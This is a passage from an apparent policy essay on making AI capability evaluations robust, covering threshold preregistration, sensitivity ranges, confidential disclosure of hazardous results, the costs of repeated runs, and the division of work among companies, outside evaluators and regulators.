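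Preregistration doesn't stop a company from choosing a reassuring headline figure. The company may know from testing an unfinished version of the model that an 80% threshold will look much better than a 50% one. It would be safer if somebody outside the companies chose a set of alternative thresholds that they all had to use. Anterola and colleagues want a shared measurement procedure for a similar reason. They argue that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can claim to meet commitments like its competitors' while deploying models as fast as it likes.

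A fixed plan can also go out of date, because scores on a suite may reach their ceiling before the test. The evaluator should then be free to change the plan, but should report the results under both plans.

### One number for a decision

Officials who have to decide whether a model needs safeguards might reasonably object that eight kinds of result make the decision harder, and that a minister won't read a table of success rates by task.

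The headline figure can be one number, as long as a short range goes with it. For AISI's trend, it could be "4.7 months at 80% reliability, and between 4.1 and 5.0 with any one model left out". The official also needs to know whether any of the alternatives would change the decision. If safeguards take 12 months to build and every alternative puts the danger level less than 12 months away, the official can ignore the differences between them. If the alternatives put it anywhere from six to 25 months away, a single number would hide that the decision depends on the threshold.

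### Leaks and hazards

Publishing results task by task could help somebody misuse a model. If the results showed that a model reliably handles one stage of making a weapon but fails at the next, a criminal would know which kind of specialist to recruit. Details of the tasks could also end up in training data, and later models would then score higher without being more capable.

The second problem is easier to solve, because people can analyse success rates without seeing the tasks. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, yet outside researchers have refitted its curves and disputed its conclusions. Evaluators can replace task names with numbers and publish only each task's length and success rate. Governments can also keep test material private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark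 Performance*. The programme begins with models that process images, not with hacking or biology.

For hazardous subjects, numbering the tasks may not be enough, since readers could work out what the tasks are if a suite has only a few stages. The public could instead get results in broad bands of difficulty, while a regulator gets the full set. The EU already has a channel for this, because companies must give the AI Office their model reports with no redactions except those required by national security law. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to deal with the risk. Under the California and New York laws, companies send the state confidential summaries of risks from using their own models internally, but these may not contain enough detail to recalculate anything.

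Outsiders found several of the problems with time-horizon estimates by reanalysing public data, which they can't do if results are disclosed confidentially. A regulator that receives confidential results therefore needs staff who can do such reanalysis.

### The cost of repeated runs

Evaluators can meet most of the standard without new runs. They can change the reliability level, fit another curve, leave out a model, or count the tasks at the ceiling. If they keep full records of every attempt, they can also apply a different pass criterion later.

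A single long run can give results for several token budgets. If a model finishes a task after 8 million tokens, it would have failed with a limit of 2.5 million and passed with a limit of 10 million. This works if the model isn't told its limit, since it may work differently when told it could run out of tokens.

Testing with larger budgets costs more, but not much by the standards of AI companies. AISI's runs cost $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, ten runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model, which is a significant expense for a small non-profit that tests dozens of models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

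The objection is strongest for studies of people, because it is impractical to repeat an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices for every model and threshold. The best an evaluator can do is record every stage of the trial, so that others can reanalyse it under different pass criteria.

Evaluators can also test more thoroughly where the answer is in doubt. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers running part of a benchmark first, then the rest if a model's score comes close to an area of concern. The same approach would suit sensitivity analyses, provided the developer decides in advance what counts as close.

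### Who should do what

AI companies should do most of this work because they have the models, the records and the money. They should preregister the headline figure, run the fixed set of alternatives and record every attempt. They should also keep old models available for testing, since nobody can link a new test suite to an old one without them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who test a model from those who develop it. This would make a convenient choice of threshold less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because both groups work for the same company.

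Outside evaluators should check a company's choices as well as its arithmetic. They could rerun a sample of tasks, re-mark some attempts under a stricter or looser pass criterion, and add an analysis that the company didn't choose. The EU Code requires companies to give each set of test results to the AI Office with at least five random examples of what the model did. Five is too few to check the effect of the pass criterion. If a different criterion would change 10% of the marks, five examples would include no changed mark 59% of the time, so the AI Office should use its power to ask for more.

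The Code also requires outside evaluators to test models, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluation teams usually need at least 20 business days. That is enough time to rerun a computer-based suite several times, but not to build a new one.

Regulators are best placed to choose the fixed set of alternatives, because only they can make every company use the same one. They should also compare forecasts with what later happened. The Code already requires a company's safety margin to take into account the accuracy of similar past assessments. If a company's forecasts at 50% reliability had repeatedly predicted capabilities a year later than they arrived, the AI Office would have good grounds to ask for a wider margin or a different threshold.
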